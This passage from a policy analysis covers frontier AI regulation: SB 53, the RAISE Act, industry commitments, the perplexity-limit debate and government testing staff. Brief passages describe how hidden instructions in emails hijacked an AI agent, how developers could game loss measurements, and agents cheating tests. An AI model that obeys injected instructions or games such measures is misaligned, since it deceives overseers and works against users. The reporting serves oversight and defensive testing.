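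The law follows the report on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers, but much less on third-party checks. Wiener's July text would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, so companies only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. The change is hard to attribute to one request. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and industry groups opposed this one, so Wiener had a reason to cut costly provisions whether or not anyone asked.

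A claim that outside testing was impossible would have been weak by then, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had just signed the EU code, which requires external evaluation. Cost is a better objection to audits, and only the companies knew what they would cost them. But the audits were more than four years away, so the state had time to collect estimates from auditors.

OpenAI's main public request, made to Newsom in August 2025, was that California treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was claiming that overlapping rules would duplicate costs, and anyone could check the overlap by comparing the texts. They overlap a good deal, but California requires companies to publish their frameworks, whereas under the EU code companies mainly show them to the AI Office. The final law contains a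 limited version of OpenAI's idea, which allows the state to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote. It already published a safety framework, so the law would burden it less than a competitor that did not. Critics of "bootleggers and Baptists" coalitions expect this pattern, but it would also occur if a company had adopted a sensible practice early and wanted others to do the same. The endorsement alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

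### The RAISE Act: what passed and what New York will enforce

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign bills on the condition that legislators amend them in the next session. Legislators passed the agreed amendments in early 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

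| Subject | Text passed in June 2025 | Text after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold for a large developer | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
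| Dedicated state office | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The biggest loss is the June text's ban, which would have let the state argue that a company should not have released a model at all. Under the amended law, the state mostly has to show that the company failed to publish, report or follow something.

Industry groups had opposed the bill largely because it would add to a patchwork of state laws, and many wanted Congress to act instead. These are arguments about cost and federal authority. By the autumn, legislators could easily check the patchwork argument by comparing the RAISE Act with California's SB 53. Hochul addressed the differences by copying much of the Californian text. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result but continued to ask for a national law.

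In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mistakenly warned that the bill's fines could threaten smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, answered that he had written it to exclude them. Anyone could confirm this by reading the bill's threshold, since a company that spends $100 million on computing is not small in the usual sense. Clark's complaint that the fines were too high for minor technical breaches was more reasonable, and the final fines are a tenth of the original ones. But Hochul could have reached a similar figure just by copying California's limit, which was already $1 million.

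The new threshold is harder to defend on technical grounds. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford compliance staff, but a poor measure of what a model can do. A well-funded developer with few customers could train a dangerous model and still escape most of the law. The state kept its reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, so companies did not get completely uniform rules.

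Legislators didn't need secret knowledge of a frontier model to understand any of the main changes. They knew what a ban on release meant and could compare fines without help. The companies may have made more technical arguments in private meetings, but New York's lobbying reports would list only the bill and the offices the companies contacted, not what they said.

### Federal bills up to December 2026

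In Congress, developers have fought mainly over whether states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 OpenAI and Google supported a provision that would have effectively barred state AI laws, arguing that conflicting rules would create legal uncertainty and stifle innovation. Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision in July 2025, and later attempts to bar state AI laws also failed. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

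The argument about conflicting laws has some merit for AI in general, because states have introduced hundreds of bills on subjects from hiring software to chatbots. It is weaker for frontier safety, because after the amendments of early 2026, the California and New York laws are similar enough that a developer can use much of the same paperwork for both.

In September 2025, the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also proposed binding safety rules. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The bill bears on expertise asymmetry because it would give officials first-hand evidence about models. Anthropic did not name it in either of its lobbying reports for the first half of 2026, and OpenAI did not name it in its report for late 2025. Both companies listed topics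 broad enough to include the bill, so they may still have lobbied on it.

By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, according to an American Action Forum count cited by POGO. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump on 29 September.

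Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Any bill it does not pass before the session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

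## What happens when developers write the commitments themselves?

Developers can agree on a text within weeks, but it tends to be vague, and usually nobody outside the companies is responsible for deciding whether a company has kept its commitments. Duties with a date or a number work better because outsiders can check them. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing in public about which number to use. Outsiders probably learned more from the figures the two companies published than they had from any of the agreed texts.

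### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration negotiated the White House commitments of July 2023 with seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Other companies signed later. The commitments included internal and external testing of models before release and protection of unreleased model weights. The text set no deadlines and assigned no one to check compliance.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52% and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights. But without that information, outsiders can't tell which companies guard them well.

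The British and South Korean governments announced the next set of commitments with 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in February 2025, but could choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Because the promise had a deadline, anyone could check whether it was kept. By March 2025, there were 20 signatories, and 12 had published a framework.

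The vaguer promises led to arguments that nobody could settle. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published safety information about the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

### Three efforts in late 2026

| | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Industry standards body | Dumfries House Principles |
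|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Signed on 29 September | Private talks, reported in September | Published on 4 December |
| Who held the pen | The White House and six companies; it is unclear how they divided the drafting | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | The Ditchley Foundation, in confidential talks with participants |
| Who was absent | Amazon, Microsoft, smaller developers and civil society did not sign | Meta, whose chief executive reportedly opposed the idea | The general public |
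| Most precise duty | Work with an external auditor | No published text | None |
| Who checks | The auditor, and an overseer Trump promised to name | Presumably the body itself | Nobody |

President Trump signed the Joint Commitment with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the main steps are for each company to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

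The auditor is a real addition, since California's legislators had removed mandatory audits from SB 53 a year earlier. But a company with weak controls can still pass an audit of whether those controls work. For example, a company whose control is to test its models for hacking ability once a year could pass by running the test on time, even if it releases a much stronger model every two months.

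Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company faces no set penalty for breaking it. He also said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry, so the companies would have a say in who supervises them. The accord says, though, that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

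The talks on a standards body are harder to assess because the companies have published nothing. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that the talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking before Dario Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

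FINRA has powers that an AI body would lack without a new law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. If three AI developers formed their own group, they could write excellent tests, but Meta could stay out and ignore them, and a member could leave when a test became inconvenient. An agreement among competitors to delay products might also break antitrust law.

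The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles held for AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a neutral organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with participants. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and civil society. This was a broader group than the one that signed the White House accord.

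The text contains nothing technical, though, so it is hard to see what developers' expertise could have distorted. The ten principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). They also call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, a standard every developer can already claim to meet. The Ditchley Foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to turn them into practice, including by testing systems and making clear who is accountable at each stage. Developers' knowledge would matter much more in that work than it did in the drafting.

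### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a way to measure such limits (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

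Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a new text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 before seeing each one. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.83 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.04 here. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

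overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the losses OpenAI disclosed. The middle columns below convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
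| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which it expects |

It is hard to judge danger from the numbers until someone has built and tested a model at each level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). An official or OpenAI itself would have been guessing if asked in 2023 to choose between limits of 0.80 and 0.75, but OpenAI would have found out sooner what models at those levels could do.

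Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and described three drawbacks.

The biggest problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped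 GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could, with little effort, make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In the four-token example, if the model gave the third token a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.5 and predicted the rest as before, its perplexity would jump from 2.83 to about 24. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think an auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

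Even honest developers can get numbers that aren't comparable. If a second model split the same text into two long tokens and gave the whole text the same probability, 1/64, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 2.83. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this particular problem, provided everyone uses the same text.

Kaplan's third objection was that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan said there was evidence that flawed ones had contributed to recent incidents.

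Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss as the only limit. But Pachocki had also proposed other measurements and, according to Larsen and colleagues, had listed advances outside pretraining as one of the proposal's problems. The two scientists disagree less about what perplexity measures than about whether an incomplete limit is better than none. Larsen and colleagues think an incomplete limit is better if a reasonable third party judges compliance. However, they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could make a sudden jump once someone relaxed or broke it.

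Both companies also made statements against their own interests, and these deserve extra weight. Pachocki's figures show competitors how far OpenAI has got. Kaplan conceded that some of Anthropic's training environments were flawed. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 uses that threshold to define a frontier model, and outsiders could previously only estimate how many leading models fell below it.

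### What would an outsider need to judge the dispute?

Outsiders can already check part of Kaplan's first objection by running their own tests on released models to see whether o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5. But they can't check the losses, because OpenAI measures them on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

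A proper comparison would need access to each company's models as they were before reinforcement learning, and a secret text that no model had seen in training and that someone independent held. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create this shared text. To detect gaming, auditors would also have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They would need to be skilled enough to recognise an odd design choice and independent enough to report it.

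The claim about reinforcement learning is the hardest to judge. An outsider would need incident records from several companies, and the training environments behind them, to know whether Anthropic's experience was typical. Companies guard both closely because competitors would find them valuable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much such access can achieve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several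 plausible interpretations.

Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This could resolve much of the dispute on Anthropic's side, but a common limit would require similar access at every company that signed.

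### Five companies' proposals for government

Developers have also published plans for how governments should regulate them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the plans of five companies.

| Company | Role for government before release | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Assessors, possibly assigned at random |
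| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would test models; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits under state laws |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator would license models | Testing as part of licensing |
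| Meta | No review before release, but government would get partly trained models and technical staff | No mention of external audits |

The companies all know a great deal about frontier models but disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release, so technical knowledge evidently does not settle the question. Their commercial positions may explain some of the differences. For example, random assignment of assessors would stop a company from choosing a lenient one, and only Anthropic goes into such detail on independence.

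The comparison also helps show what gets lost when companies have to agree. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a release, but the White House accord it signed relies on voluntary steps. Meta, on the other hand, signed the accord even though it promises external audits, which Meta's own plan does not mention. Either the White House persuaded Meta to accept more than it wanted, or the promise was loose enough to require little of it. The first audits should show which is true, if the companies publish them.

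### Why let companies draft, and who objects

The most obvious reason to let developers write their own commitments is speed. Kaplan answered Pachocki in twelve days, while the EU code took more than nine months from kick-off to publication. Companies' knowledge is also more current. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of AI's recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. A statute may keep relying on an old measure for years after developers know that the measure has stopped working.

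Agreement among rivals has its own value because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic would find it much easier to keep such promises if OpenAI and Google made them too. But The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree.

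As in the economic model of delegation, letting developers draft is riskier without an outside ceiling, and the White House accord has none.

Smaller developers have a different complaint, that compliance costs would hurt them more. Pielemeier and colleagues count Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, among the competitors pushing back against the leading companies' calls for regulation. A $2 million audit would hardly affect Google but could force a small company to cut part of its research team. This objection is much weaker against a limit on perplexity, which would restrict only the most advanced developers and give the others time to catch up.

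Pielemeier and colleagues, whose project promotes wider participation in AI governance, find that the companies have offered a variety of proposals without clear rules, and call for governance that is inclusive, grounded in human rights and clear about who is liable when something goes wrong. Wider participation would slow the drafting, and a human rights lawyer is unlikely to improve a formula for measuring loss. But how well developers must be able to monitor their models before they cross a limit is partly a value judgement, and the public could usefully contribute to it without understanding perplexity.

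## Can governments employ enough technical staff to check developers' claims?

Governments can hire enough people to test the main frontier models, and Britain has come close. Checking developers' other claims is harder, because it takes access to unreleased models and internal records as well as staff. British testers get that access only when companies agree. The EU has had the legal power to demand it since August 2026 but has far fewer testers. The American team is small, lost two directors in 2026 and has reportedly stopped publishing its research.

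### Three government teams

The UK AI Security Institute studies and tests models but does not enforce any law. The EU AI Office supervises developers and tests their models, mainly through its AI safety unit. The US team, part of the standards agency NIST, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and changed its name again in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the team's work includes making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

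| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 140 (2026) | Less than a third of the UK total (July 2026) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit | Unclear |
| Funding | £100m at launch | €46.5m (2025 figure) | About $15m (fiscal 2026) |
| Pay for technical posts | £65,000 to £145,000 (2025 adverts) | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale (2025) |
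| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | Legal powers since August 2026 | By agreement |

Britain's AI Security Institute reports having over 100 technical staff. The British funding figure is a starting budget, while the American one covers a single year. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the American centre, CAISI, and its staff at more than three times. If the institute still had about 250 people, CAISI had fewer than 85.

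The Commission has struggled to expand the AI Office. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). In November, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans for a further 53. When Commissioner Henna Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question in 2026, the office still had only a little over 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). Some posts may have been in both hiring plans, but the office clearly grew more slowly than the Commission had hoped.

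Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36. The Commission has since advertised about 40 more posts for 2027 in its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). These depend on the EU's budget negotiations, and some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

Estimates of how many people the work requires are rough but fairly similar. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the AI Office's compliance and safety units. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year, including $52 million for its four main areas of work. At the think tank's figure of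 $350,000 per employee, the $52 million would pay for about 150 people. All three estimates come from people who wanted larger teams, but the EU's safety unit would be too small even if the true need were half what they estimated.

CAISI's budget is further from the target. Congress allocated it $10 million out of $1.85 billion for NIST, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and a government technology loan provides most of the rest of its budget. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the $26 million that the Institute for Progress thinks would pay for little beyond basic tests of new models. According to FedScoop, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment in July 2026 to give the centre $100 million but withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know what the centre would need.

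### Pay and recruitment

Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars a year. The Institute for Progress uses the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, $195,200, as a typical salary for CAISI's technical staff, and thinks senior researchers would need special pay arrangements to earn more. At $195,200, a recruit from a frontier developer might have to take an 80% pay cut.

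Governments won't match these salaries, but Britain has shown that they can still recruit well. Its institute pays more than is typical in the civil service and accepts applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

The AI Office is in a weaker position. Its recruits must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard selection test. The European Commission offers them one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years in total. Hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

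At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. That is too few to suggest high turnover, but losing even two experienced testers matters in a unit of about 40.

CAISI can use guest researchers as well as federal employees, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It also gets tests from outside organizations. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026). This saves scarce staff time, but Meta, which develops AI models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. CAISI still needs its own chemists and engineers to tell whether such a test is too easy to pass.

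### What in-house testers can do

An official who reads a developer's submission can notice that it contradicts itself or another company's submission. A tester can also try the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a visit to the British institute, where four experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

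Experience of testing models also makes selective claims easier to spot. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A tester would ask how many attempts the company allowed and whether a patient attacker would get further. Low scores can also mislead, because a model may fail when the question itself is faulty. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's work to check for this. CAISI has published research on the opposite problem, where AI agents get high scores by cheating in tests.

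Testers can also estimate costs. Suppose a developer objects that a proposed test would cost $2 million, but government staff have run a similar test with two engineers in six weeks. At $350,000 per person per year, the government's labour cost was about $81,000. At a company that spends $1 million a year on each engineer, the same labour would cost about $231,000. Computing costs extra, and the company's model may be harder to test, but officials can ask the developer what the remaining $1.8 million is for.

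The same knowledge helps with drafting rules. A rule that requires "appropriate testing" lets the developer decide almost everything. Someone who has tested models would know to specify whether evaluators get a version without safeguards, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that setting computing thresholds and specifying what auditors can check takes people who understand how companies train models.

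### From a hijacked agent to official advice

In January 2025, the American centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute, published a test that shows how such work can improve guidance. Its staff tested an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to make it do something harmful. The strongest attack from an existing public test succeeded 11% of the time. The best new attack the staff developed with colleagues from the British institute succeeded 81% of the time.

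The staff also repeated attacks 25 times, since an attacker can try again after failing. This raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. They concluded that evaluators should keep adapting their attacks to new models, assess different kinds of harm separately and account for repeated attempts.

An official who had relied on the public test would have thought the agent much safer than it was. The staff didn't need a developer to correct this, but they did need a model they could use. Their work led to advice for evaluators, which is easier to influence than a binding rule because nobody has to pay to comply with it. In January 2026 the centre asked the public how to secure AI agents, which could lead to more detailed guidance.

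Testing experience probably also influenced the EU code, because two of its chairs had helped set up the British institute. But the chairs' confidentiality agreement makes it hard to trace any provision to a particular test.

### Access to models

CAISI and the British institute depend on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. A company that grants them access can probably influence what they test and for how long. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Weeks later, the federal agency that protects critical American infrastructure still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress. Voluntary access can also work well. The British institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the AI Office could demand it.

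A legal power strengthens officials' position even if they never use it, because a company has less to gain by refusing an informal request. The AI Office may also interview companies' staff during an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reported, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Interviews could reveal tests that a company ran but did not mention, which officials could not discover by testing the model themselves.

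However, as with the accidents of summer 2026, it is unclear whether these powers cover models still in development. If they do not, the AI Office's testers might not see a dangerous model until about the time the public does.

### Who sees the results?

A government team's findings are of little use to other drafters if confidentiality rules prevent the team from sharing them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. If the AI Office learned from a company's records that a disputed safeguard cost little, it might be unable to give the figures to outside experts revising the EU code. It could still tell the experts that it doubted the company's claim, but they would have to trust its judgement.

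Politicians can also keep results from the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that the administration told CAISSI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while it implemented an executive order. CAISSI's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so the pause may not have covered everything. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research. In May, the Commerce Department had also removed details of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

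The White House has tightened its control over the staff too. In April it removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November, the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026).

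A team with close links to the White House may find it easier to get its warnings to other agencies, which had uneven access to Mythos. But its staff will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours, so the team may be unable to correct developers in public even if it is technically independent of them.

### Staff who come from developers, or leave for them

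The people best able to check a developer's claims have often worked for a developer themselves. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from DeepMind. The AI Office's safety unit has hired from Google. These recruits know which internal tests companies run and which objections are weaker than they sound, although some of this knowledge will be out of date within a year or two.

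They may also have shares in their old company, friends there or hopes of going back. General public-service rules address some of this:

- In the US, it is a crime for officials to work on specific matters that affect their own finances, unless an exemption applies. They must also usually stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. After leaving, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on.
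- EU staff must tell their institution about any job they take within two years of leaving. It can forbid the job or set conditions if the work conflicts with its interests and relates to what they did in their last three years. The AI Office's 2026 recruitment notice mentions conflict-of-interest rules in a single sentence.
- British civil servants may need approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving, and their department can impose a waiting period.

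The evidence on how much harm the revolving door does is mixed. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office, but also studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. An AI tester who hopes to join a frontier developer may therefore have a reason to find serious flaws in its models. The risk of leniency is probably greatest once the tester has started discussing a particular job.

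Long cooling-off periods would reduce that danger but also put off good applicants, as von Knebel points out. They would be particularly awkward for the AI Office, whose contract staff must leave within six years. An engineer who takes a large pay cut for a one-year contract is unlikely to accept a ban on working in the industry afterwards. Refusing to hire from developers would be worse. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is already very small.

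A narrower restriction would keep more of the expertise. A former OpenAI engineer could sell their shares and test only other companies' models for the first year. The British institute, with over 100 technical staff, can probably arrange this easily. It is much harder for a team of 40 in which only two or three people may understand, say, how to protect model weights.

Secondments, in which an expert joins the government temporarily, avoid some of the problems of recruitment. Britain and Singapore both run such schemes across their public services, and Canada aims to bring in 50 outside leaders from technology and other sectors. But a developer's employee who will return to their old job has a stronger conflict of interest than someone who has resigned. When secondees leave, the government also loses their knowledge unless permanent staff have learned it. Secondees from universities or other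 government agencies would be safer reviewers of a developer's evidence.

A bill in Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund fellowships and other projects at NIST. The Institute for Progress supports it as a flexible way to bring in talent. Developers could then end up helping to pay the CAISI staff who test their models, so the foundation would need rules to keep donors out of decisions about staff and tests.

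### The EU's scientific panel

The EU also has a panel of 60 experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the Commission selects them for technical expertise, and they must be independent of AI providers. Unlike the EU code's chairs, they must publish their declarations of interest. Members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

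The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel cannot itself demand access or give a company orders, so the Commission could ignore its advice to avoid a dispute.

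The panel of 60 part-time experts is a useful addition to a safety unit of about 40 people, particularly on subjects such as biological weapons, where the unit may have only one or two specialists. The experts can't replace full-time testers, who need weeks with a model to find its less obvious abilities. The panel had held its first meeting by early August 2026, too late to help with the original EU code. It could influence the code's next review, which Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expect by 2027. By then, the AI Office may have a year of test results and company documents that the original drafters lacked.

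## Can public money support expertise that developers do not pay for?

Yes, but governments have so far spent little on it compared with what developers spend, and some of the main public programmes depend partly on developers' donations. Public money can pay for computing and research, which produce knowledge, and for the travel and working time people need to bring that knowledge to the meetings where others write the rules. Nobody appears to have shown that either kind of public funding has changed a frontier AI safety rule.

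### Why outside expertise is scarce

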